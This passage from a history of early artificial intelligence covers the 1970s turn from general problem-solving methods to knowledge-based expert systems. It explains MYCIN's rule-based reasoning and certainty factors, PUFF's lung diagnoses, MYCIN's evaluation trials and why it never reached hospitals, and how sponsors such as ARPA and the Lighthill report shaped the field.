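The sentences Feigenbaum quoted from Goldstein and Papert do support him on method. They wrote that early researchers had hoped to find a few simple and very powerful techniques, but that a decade of work had shown programs built on uniform search or logic to be "hopelessly inefficient" on complex problems that involved a lot of knowledge. In their view, the main problem was now how to represent large amounts of knowledge so that a program could use it effectively.

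But Goldstein and Papert were describing what it would take to understand intelligence. They saw AI's fundamental goal as understanding intelligent processes in any physical form, whether brain or machine, and thought it a mistake to see the field only as an effort to make computers appear intelligent. This had been the laboratory's position for some years. Their article revised an earlier document written with Minsky and reprinted a distinction from the 1971 progress report between two strategies for improving a program. The "power" strategy is to seek faster computers, or better search and deduction, that would help with any subject. The "knowledge" strategy is to seek better ways to express, recognize and use particular kinds of knowledge.

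Minsky and Papert favored the knowledge strategy, but they called the contrast a caricature of a tradeoff that they did not yet know how to discuss. The chapter in which they drew it opens with their long-range goal of understanding "general intelligence". They suggested that a very intelligent person might be so because of his knowledge about how to organize knowledge, while the rest of his thinking differed little from a child's.

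In the report, Minsky and Papert cited DENDRAL as an example of what researchers could already do. They listed it, along with programs for algebra and chess, among bodies of knowledge that were "logically deep but epistemologically narrow." They wanted the next step to be broad knowledge, even if it was shallow. They estimated that the common sense needed to get to an airport or change a tire would fill a small book. They thought researchers had no right to expect new problems to become easy for a machine until it had roughly the breadth of knowledge a child acquires in elementary school.

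Minsky and Papert planned to build "micro-worlds", simplified models of small parts of reality, and then learn how to join them together. Their example was an engineer who analyzes a machine by first assuming that all its parts are perfectly rigid and free of friction. He calculates that the machine offers infinite resistance at a certain frequency. He recognizes this absurd result as the sign of a resonance, so he switches to a model with some damping to study the region around that frequency. He ignores the second model's predictions elsewhere because he knows they are probably wrong. Both models are literally false, but he has the skill to know what each is good for. Minsky and Papert regarded this use of simplified knowledge as a central problem for AI.

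The laboratory also studied children's stories, and Eugene Charniak, a graduate student, built a program to interpret them. In one story, Penny and Janet are shopping for a present for Jack's birthday. Janet decides on a top, and Penny objects that Jack already has one and will make her take it back. A reader knows that "it" means the new top, although a simple rule of grammar, such as choosing the last top mentioned, would pick the old one. Goldstein and Papert compared two ways a program might get this right. It could deduce the answer from general facts, such as that stores exchange goods in good condition and that unused goods are in good condition. That would save memory, but the program would have to determine that it needed those two facts and find them among all the others it stored. Alternatively, it could store a packet of knowledge about birthday parties that included the familiar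 problem of a child who already owns the present. Minsky had called such packets frames. Goldstein and Papert preferred them because specific knowledge could often solve problems that people assumed required general principles.

This preference for particular knowledge was as strong as Feigenbaum's, but its aim was to understand ordinary language. The MIT group was also interested in some general knowledge. Gerald Sussman's program HACKER learned to build towers of toy blocks by correcting its own mistakes. Asked to put block A on B and B on C, it first put A on B, then had to take A off again to move B. HACKER recognized this as a general type of mistake, in which preparing for one goal undoes another. It reversed the two steps and made a note to build towers from the bottom up. Knowledge about that type of mistake could apply to many kinds of plans, but HACKER did not test this, since it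 worked only with blocks.

There was less evidence for the MIT program than for expert systems. Charniak's work on stories and Sussman's work on blocks were demonstrations on tiny problems, and parts of frame theory did not yet exist as programs. Goldstein and Papert listed learning first among their unanswered questions, because a theory that relies on much stored knowledge has to explain where that knowledge comes from. They had good grounds for thinking that uniform methods had failed, but they only hoped that frames and micro-worlds would together produce general intelligence.

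### McCarthy, Newell and Simon

John McCarthy, who gave AI its name, won the Turing Award, the highest honor in computing, in 1971 and gave his award lecture on generality. He never published the lecture because he could not put his thoughts into a form that satisfied him. He tried again in *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, 1986), where he judged the problem "almost as unsolved as ever."

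McCarthy had believed since 1958 that a program should hold its beliefs about the world explicitly, because a small change in behavior usually corresponds to a small change in belief. He wanted to state those beliefs in logic, independently of any particular use. His example was the fact that colliding objects make a noise. A person can use this fact to make a noise, to avoid making one or to explain one. Someone who hears brakes squeal but no crash can use it to conclude that the cars missed each other. He thought the key problem was finding a language for general common-sense knowledge, which could then be put in a database that any program could consult.

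The expert systems fell short of this standard. MYCIN had many rules for inferring which bacterium was causing an illness, but McCarthy noted that it could not express the fact that bacteria are organisms that grow in the body. He also gave an example from canning. If any sealed container with no live bacteria inside counts as sterile, and heat kills bacteria, a person can infer that heating a sealed can will sterilize it. A typical rule-based program applies its rules only to individual named things, so it would have to deal with the bacteria one at a time and could never reach the general conclusion. Programmers who accepted such limits got a program that ran relatively fast.

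MYCIN's inability to reason about canning is a strong objection to any suggestion that adding more rules of the same type would eventually produce common sense, though not to MYCIN as a medical program, which had no need to reason about canning. McCarthy's own approach also had serious problems, which he openly admitted. The theorem provers of 1969 ran too slowly because they could not control their search. Even a simple axiom, such as "birds can fly", needed exceptions for penguins, dead birds and, in his example, birds with their feet encased in concrete, and one could always think of more. He had no working system to compare with MYCIN. He wrote that he might have been discouraged if people with other approaches were having significant success in achieving generality, but he evidently did not think they were.

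Newell and Simon kept looking for generality in the method. McCarthy thought GPS had failed because most problems do not consist of transforming one expression into another, and because most of the knowledge needed to solve problems is hard to express as rules for such transformations. He still credited GPS as the first program to separate the handling of goals from the subject matter, and said that if it had turned out to be truly general, perhaps Newell and Simon's predictions of rapid success would have come true. By the mid-1980s Newell was working on a successor called SOAR, which also treated problem solving as a series of changes from one state to another but allowed much more freedom in describing the states. Newell had written in 1969 that general methods have less power, but he evidently saw this as a difficulty to overcome, since he kept pursuing generality.

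### Two separate decisions

Turning to knowledge and narrowing the goal were thus separate decisions. Minsky, Papert and Goldstein turned to knowledge without narrowing their goal. McCarthy had always wanted explicit knowledge, and he continued to want it for general purposes. Newell and Simon did neither, at least in their main line of work. *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence* (Geffner, 2018) describes a similar split. When programs kept failing in situations their programmers had not foreseen, some researchers narrowed the domain until they could spell out all the relevant knowledge, which led to expert systems, while others set out to write down common sense.

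Feigenbaum and the builders of expert systems made both decisions, though their narrowing had limits. Feigenbaum divided the field into people who wanted to build intelligent artifacts and people who wanted to explain human thought, and he spoke for the builders, who he said were by then "by far the larger" group. He gave them the ambitious long-range goal of a computer that could work out how to do what a user wanted, even if the user described it in vague or mistaken English. Lindsay and colleagues wrote in 1993 that the DENDRAL project had sought generality by automating the acquisition of knowledge. The Stanford group narrowed only the kind of program it built and the standard by which it judged success.

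The history of production systems shows this change. Newell and Simon had developed these programs, which are made up of rules that pair a condition with an action, and designers kept the basic machinery independent of any domain. In a 1977 conference paper, Lenat explained that they did this so the programs could simulate people, who "at least purportedly" behave reasonably in every domain. He argued that recent rule-based programs, including those from Stanford, had shown that a builder who only wanted good performance would do better without this restriction.

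A researcher could therefore accept Feigenbaum's argument about method without giving up on general AI. But the argument made the goal look harder to reach. If general intelligence required broad knowledge as well as a good method, its arrival would depend on how fast people or programs could gather that knowledge. In 1977, a team of engineers and a specialist still needed weeks to produce a few dozen rules about lung disease.

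## How a rule-based expert system reasoned, and how well

MYCIN, the program whose inference engine PUFF borrowed, advised doctors on treating severe infections. Researchers at Stanford began work on it in 1972, and Edward Shortliffe described the first version in his 1974 doctoral dissertation. It dealt at first with bacteremia (bacteria in the blood) and later also with meningitis (an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord). Newell, in his *Foreword* to a 1984 book on the project, called MYCIN the "granddaddy of expert systems", although the Stanford laboratory itself gave that place to DENDRAL.

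Doctors often have to treat these infections before the laboratory has identified the organism. They guess which organisms are likely or especially dangerous, then choose drugs that work against those organisms and that the patient can tolerate. MYCIN was meant to give the advice a specialist would give at that point.

MYCIN's builders also wanted to find out how much a program could do with rules alone. Much of DENDRAL's knowledge was in ordinary program code, which was hard to change. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the 1984 book, MYCIN's builders tried to put all the knowledge used for inference into rules and to keep it separate from the procedure that applied them. The program eventually had about 450 rules and about 1,000 facts in tables.

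### Working backward from a conclusion

Each rule pairs a set of conditions with a conclusion. Rule 85 concerns *Pseudomonas*, an aggressive bacterium that resists most common antibiotics. It has three conditions: the organism is gram-negative (it does not keep the violet dye used in a standard laboratory stain), the organism is rod-shaped, and the patient is a "compromised host", someone with weakened defenses against infection. If all three hold, there is "suggestive evidence", with a weight of 0.6, that the organism is *Pseudomonas*.

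MYCIN used such rules by backward chaining, starting from a possible conclusion and looking for facts that would support it. Here the goal was to identify the organism. An index listed the rules that could conclude something about identity, and MYCIN tried each in turn. When it reached Rule 85, it first checked whether any fact it already had made one of the conditions false. If the organism was already recorded as a sphere, MYCIN dropped the rule without asking any questions.

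Otherwise MYCIN takes the conditions one at a time. The stain and the shape are laboratory results, so it asks the doctor for them. Whether the patient is a compromised host is more of a judgment, so the program can make that a new goal and look up the rules that conclude it. If one of those rules depends on whether the patient is taking a drug that suppresses the immune system, the doctor can answer directly, and the chain ends there. If the answer is yes, MYCIN concludes that the patient is a compromised host, returns to Rule 85 and records its evidence for *Pseudomonas*. It then goes on to the other rules about identity, since the evidence may support several organisms.

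GPS had set up subgoals in a similar way, and the method was already well known. MYCIN's builders were somewhat surprised that something so simple was adequate for expert-level reasoning. One reason it was adequate is that the search was small. MYCIN had a fixed list of 120 organisms and gathered evidence for and against each one separately, so it never had to compare the more than 3.5 billion possible combinations of six organisms. It could have gone straight down the list and reached the same diagnoses, though the consultation would have been tedious.

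Much of the remaining work on control went into keeping the questions sensible. For instance, the group added a rule that concluded a patient was not pregnant as soon as the doctor entered "male". Without it, MYCIN might have worked through several earlier conditions of a rule about pregnancy before determining that the rule could not apply.

### Answering "why" and "how"

Because doctors are responsible for the drugs they prescribe, Shortliffe's group assumed doctors would not take advice from a program they could not question. *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) argued that both experts and non-experts were more likely to accept a program that could explain its reasoning.

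Backward chaining made basic explanations easy, because MYCIN only had to keep a record of the rules it was using. If it asked about immunosuppressive drugs and the doctor typed "why", it displayed the rule that would use the answer to decide whether the patient was a compromised host. A second "why" displayed Rule 85, which depended on that conclusion. The doctor could also ask "how" MYCIN had established a fact, and it would show the rules used to infer it or report that the doctor had entered it.

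Randall Davis, another member of the group, used the same kind of record in a program called TEIRESIAS. A specialist who disagreed with MYCIN's advice could trace the conclusion back through the rules, then correct a wrong rule or add a missing one without a programmer. The specialist largely had to decide for himself which rule was at fault.

These explanations accurately reported which rules the program had used, but they could not explain why a rule was true. MYCIN treated a causal claim, such as "streptomycin can cause deafness", in much the same way as a statistical association. William Clancey discovered that this was a problem when he built GUIDON, which tried to teach students from MYCIN's rules. Knowledge good enough for diagnosis was not good enough for teaching, contrary to what the group had assumed. A rule might go straight from an observation to a diagnosis and leave out two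 or three steps that a student needed to understand it.

### Certainty factors

DENDRAL's rules were flat statements of what could and could not happen. The physicians who worked on MYCIN instead said that a finding "suggests" an organism or "lends credence to" it. The group therefore gave each conclusion a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter of the 1984 book, describes how certainty factors worked and what the group later found wrong with them.

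MYCIN scores a rule's conditions together, using the certainty of the least certain one. If the stain and shape in Rule 85 are definite but MYCIN is only 0.8 sure that the patient is a compromised host, the conditions get 0.8. The program multiplies this by the rule's own weight, 0.6, so *Pseudomonas* gets 0.48. If the conditions score 0.2 or less, the rule does nothing. This cutoff mainly keeps MYCIN from asking questions that could have little effect on its advice.

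When two rules support the same conclusion, MYCIN combines their certainty factors with this formula:

CF = CF₁ + CF₂(1 − CF₁)

The second piece of evidence removes a share of the doubt that the first one left. If another rule contributes 0.4 for *Pseudomonas*, the total becomes 0.48 + 0.4 × 0.52, or about 0.69. The order of the evidence does not affect the total, which never exceeds 1.

A certainty factor measures how much evidence strengthens belief in a conclusion, rather than how probable the conclusion is. The physicians estimated this change in belief, which the original theory defined as the increase in probability divided by the largest increase possible. If a finding raises the chance that an organism is present from 20 to 60 percent, the increase is 40 points out of a possible 80, so the certainty factor is 0.5. Two such findings combine to 0.75, which corresponds to a probability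 of 80 percent.

Probability theory may give a different answer. If the two findings are independent, both when the organism is present and when it is absent, the correct probability is 90 percent. If the second finding merely restates the first, it is still 60 percent. MYCIN's formula gives 80 percent in both cases because it has no information about how the findings are related. Heckerman showed in *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* that the original definition of the numbers was inconsistent with the formulas for combining them. The definition could be repaired, but the evidence would then have to be independent in the sense just described.

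MYCIN's evidence was often not independent. Its builders deliberately included overlapping rules so that one missing test result would not ruin a diagnosis, and they acknowledged that this conflicted with the assumption of independence. The way someone wrote down the same knowledge could also change the result. Suppose any one of three findings supports a conclusion with a weight of 0.5, and all three are present. A single rule that lists them as alternatives gives 0.5, while three separate rules give 0.875.

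The formula also allows many pieces of weak evidence to add up to near certainty. Ten rules worth 0.2 each give 0.89. Until about 1977, a single contrary rule could also outweigh a lot of strong evidence, because the program subtracted the total evidence against a conclusion from the total in favor. Eight or nine good rules might bring an organism to 0.999, but one contrary rule worth 0.8 would leave it at 0.199, just under the cutoff. William van Melle, a member of the group, changed the formula for conflicting evidence so that the same case came out at about 0.99.

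The obvious alternative, using probabilities throughout, required more numbers than the physicians could supply. The physicians were also unwilling to separate the chance that an organism was present from the danger of failing to treat it. The weights for *Pseudomonas* were higher partly because it often kills. The builders eventually decided that their numbers were best understood as measures of how important it was to act on a conclusion, which seems right for a program that gave advice on treatment. That reading also makes the numbers hard to defend as a theory of evidence. Barclay Adams of Massachusetts General Hospital, who analyzed the method's assumptions in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* (1976), thought the assumptions might do little harm in MYCIN but seriously limit the method elsewhere. If MYCIN had needed to choose a single best diagnosis instead of a group of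 likely ones, its choice would have been open to doubt.

### A patient with damaged lungs

PUFF did have to choose. In the case that Feigenbaum printed in his 1977 essay, the patient had smoked the equivalent of a pack a day for 48 years, and the referring diagnosis was bronchitis. PUFF graded the obstruction of the patient's airways from three measures of airflow. Two indicated "moderately severe" obstruction, with a certainty factor of 0.7 each, and the third indicated "severe" with 0.9. The two that agreed combined as follows:

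0.7 + 0.7 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.91

PUFF therefore chose "moderately severe", by 0.91 to 0.90. If the two weights had each been 0.68, their combined weight would have been just under 0.90 and PUFF would have chosen "severe". The formula counted the two measures as separate evidence, although both came from the same test, in which the patient breathed in and out through a tube. The choice between the two grades was close to arbitrary. A difference of one grade may not matter much to treatment, but Adams's concern about picking a single best answer clearly applies.

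The rest of the diagnosis was better supported. PUFF's Rule 31 gives a diagnosis of emphysema a weight of 0.9 if four conditions hold. The patient must have at least a mild obstruction and at least a mild defect in the passage of gas from the lungs to the blood. This patient's gas passed into the blood at 48 percent of the expected rate, which is a clear defect. Total lung capacity must be at least 110 percent of the predicted value, and this patient's was 127 percent. The share of that capacity still filled with air after a full breath out must be at least 10 points above the prediction, and it was 21 points above. PUFF treated the patient's productive cough as a sign of bronchitis and reported a mixture of the two diseases.

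The project's engineers and a lung specialist at the Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco drew PUFF's 55 rules from 100 cases chosen to cover the range of diseases. This took under 50 hours of the specialist's time and less than 20 person-weeks of engineering. They then tried the program on 150 other cases. Its diagnoses agreed with an expert's in about 90 to 100 percent of them, depending on the disease and on whether a match had to be exact or could be off by one degree of severity.

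This is better evidence than DENDRAL's results for ketones, because PUFF's builders had not adjusted the rules to fit the test cases. But PUFF was compared with an expert's reading, so the test measured how closely the rules reproduced the expert's judgment rather than whether that judgment was right. The cases also came from a single laboratory, which had already taken the measurements and had a routine way of interpreting them.

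### Three trials of MYCIN

MYCIN's builders put more work into evaluation, partly because their first results were hard to interpret. In the first trial, which Shortliffe reported in his dissertation, five infectious-disease specialists at Stanford reviewed the program's advice on 15 patients with bacteremia. They approved of just under 75 percent of it. The group then improved the rules and ran a second trial with 15 patients and ten specialists, half of them from other institutions. Approval was again about 75 percent. *The Problem of Evaluation*, the 1984 book's chapter on testing, describes this result as discouraging, since the group wanted a majority of experts to approve of the advice in at least 90 percent of cases before any doctor used it.

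The specialists in both trials knew they were judging a computer. *The Problem of Evaluation* quotes one specialist in the second trial who doubted that the program grasped how ill a patient was and thought a doctor would need to see the patient to tell. Nobody had measured how often specialists approved of each other's advice, so there was no way to tell whether 75 percent was a poor score.

The third trial dealt with both problems. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), first published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, reports the results. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked selected ten difficult cases of meningitis from the records of a county hospital, and the researchers summarized each case up to the start of treatment. MYCIN received only the information in the summaries, and nobody altered the program. Five members of Stanford's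 infectious-disease faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student prescribed treatment from the same summaries, with no time limit and any books they wanted. Their eight sets of prescriptions, MYCIN's set and the treatments the patients had actually received made ten sets in all.

Eight meningitis specialists from other institutions then rated all the prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one of the ten prescribers was a program. With ten cases and eight judges, each prescriber received 80 ratings.

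| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (of 80) | Cases approved by most judges (of 10) | Cases where treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty member | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated faculty member | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
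| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The faculty averaged 55.5 percent, so MYCIN's 75 percent in the earlier trials now looked respectable. The program finished only two ratings ahead of the best Stanford specialist, too narrow a lead to be meaningful. Yu and colleagues found a statistically significant difference among the ten prescribers taken together, which is not surprising given that the student scored 30 percent. The result does support their more modest conclusion that MYCIN's choices compared favorably with those of the Stanford specialists.

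The judges also disagreed with each other. Reed Letsinger, a graduate student who later reanalyzed the data for the group, calculated that two judges would disagree about 40 percent of the time on whether a treatment was acceptable. MYCIN failed to win a majority in three cases, each time because it prescribed penicillin alone while other specialists wanted two drugs or a different combination. In one of those cases, four of the eight judges had also chosen penicillin alone. Letsinger scored the judges' own prescriptions too, where he could match them to prescriptions that the other judges had rated. They averaged about 70 percent, and half of the judges scored higher than MYCIN. By this measure, the program was about as good as a typical national authority on meningitis.

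Ten cases are very few, as Yu and colleagues acknowledged. The written summaries may also have helped the program, because someone had already examined the patient, ordered tests and decided which findings to record. A doctor at the bedside has to do all of that.

### What happened when the numbers got cruder

In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper reran the ten meningitis cases to find out how much MYCIN depended on its certainty factors, the weights in its rules. They rounded the weights to coarser and coarser scales and changed nothing else. With weights rounded to the nearest 0.2, the program recommended the same treatment in all ten cases, although it listed different organisms in three. When the only weights were 0, 0.5 and 1, the list of organisms changed in nine cases, but the treatment changed in only three.

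The group concluded that what the rules contained mattered more than their exact weights. This is useful evidence for the knowledge principle, since few experiments of the period held a program's rules constant and varied something else. But the experiment did not test a different inference method, and some of the stability came from the medical subject matter. One antibiotic works against many organisms, so a mistake about the organism often makes no difference to the prescription. MYCIN's chains of inference were also short, and a single rule often settled a point, so errors had little chance to build up. A program with longer chains, or one that had to choose between two close answers as PUFF did, might have been much more sensitive to the weights.

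The results help explain why the formula became popular despite its weak foundations. *The Certainty-Factor Model*, an encyclopedia article, reports that the formula became the standard way to handle uncertainty in rule-based systems.

### The engine without the medicine

PUFF was possible because MYCIN's engine contained no medical knowledge. *Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program* (Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1975) already examined how far the method was independent of its domain. The group combined the engine with MYCIN's explanation facilities and tools for writing and checking rules to make a separate system, EMYCIN.

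Researchers used EMYCIN to build PUFF as well as programs for blood-clotting disorders and complications of pregnancy, and demonstrations followed in electronics, tax advice and software consulting. SACON, which advised engineers on how to analyze a structure, needed no certainty factors because its rules were all either true or false. Wyatt, of University College London, credits the release of EMYCIN with encouraging widespread experiments with expert systems in universities and companies in the early 1980s.

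The builders of narrow programs had thus produced a general method, though a limited one. They noticed its resemblance to earlier attempts at a general problem solver, but wrote in *Major Lessons from This Work* that EMYCIN's generality was "intended to be strongly bounded". EMYCIN suited problems in which someone collects facts once and wants to know which items on a fixed list best explain them. Much diagnosis of both machines and people fits that description, but planning, design, and monitoring a patient whose condition changes by the hour do not.

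EMYCIN could not handle all of MYCIN's work. MYCIN had to choose the smallest set of drugs that covered every likely organism, while avoiding any that might harm the patient. This required many comparisons between alternatives, which the group could not easily express in rules, so they wrote special procedures for it. When they built programs to monitor patients over time, they abandoned the EMYCIN framework altogether. In their experience, EMYCIN's suitability depended much more on whether a problem had the same structure as diagnosis than on its subject. Users had to recognize that structure themselves before using EMYCIN, because the program could not do it for them.

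### Why MYCIN never reached the wards

The original plan was to install MYCIN in a hospital and test whether it reduced bad prescriptions. In December 1976 Shortliffe, van Melle and colleagues (1976) described it as working in a research setting and said routine use would require further evaluation. The hospital experiment never took place. In 1978 the group retired the rules about infectious disease, a year before the favorable results on meningitis appeared.

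*Major Lessons from This Work* gives several reasons other than the quality of the advice. Most doctors would have preferred to phone a specialist. A consultation usually involved 50 or 60 questions, and the number grew as the group added rules. Doctors had to type the answers, including laboratory results that were already on other computers in the same building, and they could not enter an important fact until the program prompted them for it.

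All that effort also produced advice on only a very narrow range of problems. MYCIN was useful only if the doctor already knew that the patient probably had bacteremia or meningitis, and it depended on sensible answers to its questions. John McCarthy once told it that a sample from a male patient had come from amniotic fluid, the fluid around a fetus, and MYCIN accepted this. The doctors most likely to need such help worked outside universities, and MYCIN's developers rarely met them. The physicians at Stanford's teaching hospital either did not need or did not want the help.

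Cost was another obstacle. MYCIN ran on a kind of computer that hospitals did not have, and the group had little interest in rewriting a large program for smaller machines. The National Institutes of Health paid for the first three years. After that, the group found money for AI research but none for the medical side, and by 1977 its medical collaborators were moving on. In their account, the builders mention legal liability mostly as a reason doctors needed explanations. In 1979, Yu and colleagues listed it among several unanswered questions, along with cost and the effect on patients.

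The builders admitted that they had believed in a "better mousetrap" theory, which they later called naive, that people would adopt a program if it solved an important problem well. PUFF avoided part of the trouble because it could take its measurements directly from the laboratory's instruments. Shortliffe's group chose cancer drug treatment as the subject of his next program, ONCOCIN, largely because doctors already recorded their patients' progress on a standard form. Doctors could fill in the same form on a screen, in any order, and the program could offer advice when their own plan seemed to need it.

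## Who paid for expert systems, and what they were promised

Sponsors affected which AI programs got built in the 1970s, as the MYCIN group found when its medical funding ran out. It is less clear that they caused the turn to knowledge-based systems, because the technical argument for it came before most of their pressure.

### The Mansfield Amendment

In the 1960s the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) was the main American sponsor of AI. It gave a few laboratories a lot of money and let them decide how to use it. *Building the Second Mind, 1961-1980* (Skinner, 2012) credits this freedom with much of the field's early progress. Skinner argues that the Vietnam War then made people question defense spending in general, which reduced funding for AI.

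On 19 November 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which allowed the Defense Department to pay for basic research only if the research had "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation." Congress loosened the wording a year later, but the department's research agency, ARPA, kept moving toward applications. In March 1972 it added "Defense" to its name and became DARPA. The same year, the University of Southern California opened an institute for applied work, and DARPA provided much of its first funding.

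Shakey, the mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute, was one of the projects that lost funding, and it ended in 1972 when DARPA declined to continue. Nilsson, who worked on the robot, recalls that his group still had large plans for it. They were particularly interested in hierarchical planning, in which a program settles the main steps of a plan before the details. Someone planning a trip to work, for example, first chooses between the subway and the car, then decides which keys to take. This needs much less search than planning every small action from the start.

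Nilsson's group then persuaded DARPA to pay for a "computer-based consultant", which had an obvious military use. By his account, the project largely repeated the Shakey research, except that a person carried out the program's plans instead of a robot. Losing the robot mattered, since much of the difficulty of Shakey lay in seeing and moving. But the researchers went on studying planning, a fairly general problem, under a more practical description. A list of funded projects from these years may therefore make the research seem to have changed more than it did.

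### A target for speech

DARPA's work on speech shows the new style of funding more clearly. Early in 1970 Larry Roberts, who ran the agency's computing office, asked Cordell Green, an Army lieutenant who supervised its AI projects, for a feasibility study on speech recognition. Green called a meeting at Carnegie Mellon University that March, and a study group led by Newell worked out a target. In 1971 the agency began a five-year program to build systems that could handle connected speech from several cooperative speakers, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and errors of meaning in fewer than 10 percent of sentences. The speakers would use a good microphone in a quiet room and talk about one limited subject.

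Speech recognition suited the argument for building knowledge into programs because sound alone is often ambiguous. Nilsson's example is that "recognize speech" sounds much like "wreck a nice beach." Hearsay, an early Carnegie Mellon program, dealt with this by combining specialized modules. One handled speech sounds, another grammar and a third chess, since the speaker was calling out chess moves. If a sound could be either of two words and only one of them made a legal move, the chess module could choose that word.

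In 1976 another Carnegie Mellon program, Harpy, met the target. It had a vocabulary of 1,011 words and misunderstood about 5 percent of sentences. Its builders had combined the pronunciations of words and the rules of a small artificial grammar into a single network of permitted sentences. Harpy searched this network for the path that best matched the sound, keeping only the most promising paths at each point. Building the network beforehand resembled what the DENDRAL group called compile mode, in which a program does much of its work on the general theory in advance. A successor to Hearsay came close to the target, while systems from two other contractors fell well short.

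Harpy succeeded in large part because it had to consider so few sentences, so it was far from understanding ordinary conversation. The program's precise target made the result easy to judge. Although Harpy met that target, DARPA did not pay for a second five-year program, and large-scale funding for speech research returned only in the 1980s.

### The Lighthill report

In Britain, the Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge hydrodynamicist, to assess the field. In his 1973 report, he supported work on advanced automation and on computer models of the nervous system, but harshly criticized the research meant to connect the two, in which he included robotics and language. He wrote that no part of the field had "produced the major impact that was then promised" around 1960. He also argued that search methods that worked on toy problems would fail on real ones because of the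 combinatorial explosion.

The DENDRAL group had made much the same complaint about general search two years earlier, but took it as a reason to put more knowledge into programs, while Lighthill took it as a reason to do less of the research. According to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, the government then ended support for AI at all but two universities. The cuts stopped work on Edinburgh's robot, FREDDY, and Donald Michie, who had led that work, later called the decision "an outrage". Some funding continued even at Edinburgh, where the same council supported a hierarchical planning program in 1975 and 1976. On the whole, Lighthill's report does more to explain why there was less AI in Britain than why American researchers turned to expert systems.

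### What Stanford told its sponsors

The Mansfield Amendment did not apply to the National Institutes of Health, which paid for MYCIN's first years. But health agencies had their own mission, and Stanford's researchers wrote their proposals to fit it. In the second half of the 1970s, they asked for support for PUFF and a companion program that would advise on patients who needed a ventilator, in a grant application under Lederberg's name. "The improved care of the sick patient is our objective," they wrote. They also said that success would lay a foundation for interpreting physiological measurements more generally.

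The applicants attached an overview of AI that Feigenbaum had written in May 1975, partly with ARPA in mind (he still used the agency's old name). He predicted that over the next five years researchers would build high-performance programs for science, medicine, electronics and management. He added that "with appropriate stimulus from ARPA, or other service agencies," these priorities could move toward defense problems, such as interpreting sonar or seismic signals. He treated the method as settled but offered sponsors a say in the domain. The offer was reasonable because the same kind of program could serve several fields, but it also shows how flexible the applied goals were.

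Feigenbaum wrote that researchers had pursued general problem solving vigorously for ten years and had "temporarily (at least)" set it aside while they studied knowledge. He said none of the coming applications would be "general problem solvers" of the old kind. He gave technical reasons for this. General theorem provers could not exploit the particular features of a class of problems, and in practice they had found only shallow proofs.

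He was less cautious about particular achievements. He thought that within five years a program might write operating-system code for a small laboratory computer from a scientist's description of what it should do. He expected psychologists to understand short-term memory so well by then that it would "cease to be of major theoretical interest." If AI researchers worked successfully on human vision, he wrote, their ideas would visibly influence psychologists' theories of it within five years and take them over completely within ten. None of this happened on schedule, though the vision forecast was conditional. But he correctly predicted that expert programs would spread through science and medicine, and he put a general office assistant "well beyond the horizon."

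Feigenbaum, a leading researcher, put dates on these forecasts at a time when dated forecasts of human-level AI had become rare. He still made confident predictions, but about narrower things that a sponsor could imagine paying for.

### Did the money cause the shift?

Researchers had a technical case for specialized knowledge before funding tightened, which rules out the simplest version of the claim. Work on DENDRAL began in 1965, four years before the Mansfield Amendment. Feigenbaum proposed his "law of nature" about generality and power in 1968, and Newell made his version of the argument in 1969. Nilsson finds the knowledge principle already implicit in Feigenbaum's 1968 paper. Shakey lost its support only in 1972, and Lighthill reported a year later.

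Sponsors are a more likely cause of the turn toward applications. Nilsson attributes it to AI methods having become strong enough for realistic problems and, "perhaps more importantly," to the Defense Department having to work within the amendment. Feigenbaum warned in 1975 that his forecasts were uncertain partly because ARPA's priorities would have a large effect on what would "normally" happen. He was trying to interest the agency in his plans, but he had no obvious reason to exaggerate its power to upset his predictions.

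But sponsorship does not explain the whole pattern. MIT's laboratory also depended on ARPA, and Minsky and Papert turned to knowledge there without giving up general intelligence as their goal. Stanford built MYCIN with health funding that the amendment did not affect. Most likely, researchers started the shift for technical reasons, and applied funding helped it spread by rewarding programs with a definite user and making projects like Shakey harder to fund.

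Total spending also held up better than the word "cuts" suggests. Nilsson, in a passage Muehlhauser quotes, calls the years from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes" and says that the promise of applications sustained overall funding. In the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018), the transcript of a meeting of expert-system pioneers, Feigenbaum recalls a talk by Stephen Lukasik, a director of the agency. Lukasik drew the budget of a typical project, which fell to zero in five years, then drew a flat line across the blackboard for AI. Feigenbaum dated the talk to the 1960s, but Lukasik became director only in the early 1970s, so the date is doubtful. Feigenbaum added that AI's funding varied a little with whether George Heilmeier, a later director, was in charge. Researchers often remember Heilmeier as the man who demanded applications, but Skinner describes him more sympathetically, as a mediator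 between AI's leaders and the Pentagon.

### What R1 did for Digital

By 1980 expert systems had a new kind of sponsor, a computer manufacturer. The Digital Equipment Corporation sold its VAX computers in many combinations of processors, memory, disks, cabinets and cables. A typical system had about 90 components, and someone had to check that each order was complete and work out how the parts fitted together. In 1978 Digital and a group under John McDermott at Carnegie Mellon began building a program to do this, called R1 and later XCON. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) reviewed its history along with several other projects.

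R1 took a customer's order, added or substituted parts where necessary, and produced diagrams showing where each component went. Its rules resembled MYCIN's, but it worked forward from the order instead of backward from a conclusion. For example, one rule applied when R1 was placing a certain kind of module in a box and had chosen the next module to try. If the rule's other conditions also held, R1 began checking the panel space for another part. Each action changed the partial design, which made other rules applicable, until the configuration was finished. McDermott found that R1 usually had enough information at each step to choose the right action, so it had little need to search or undo its work.

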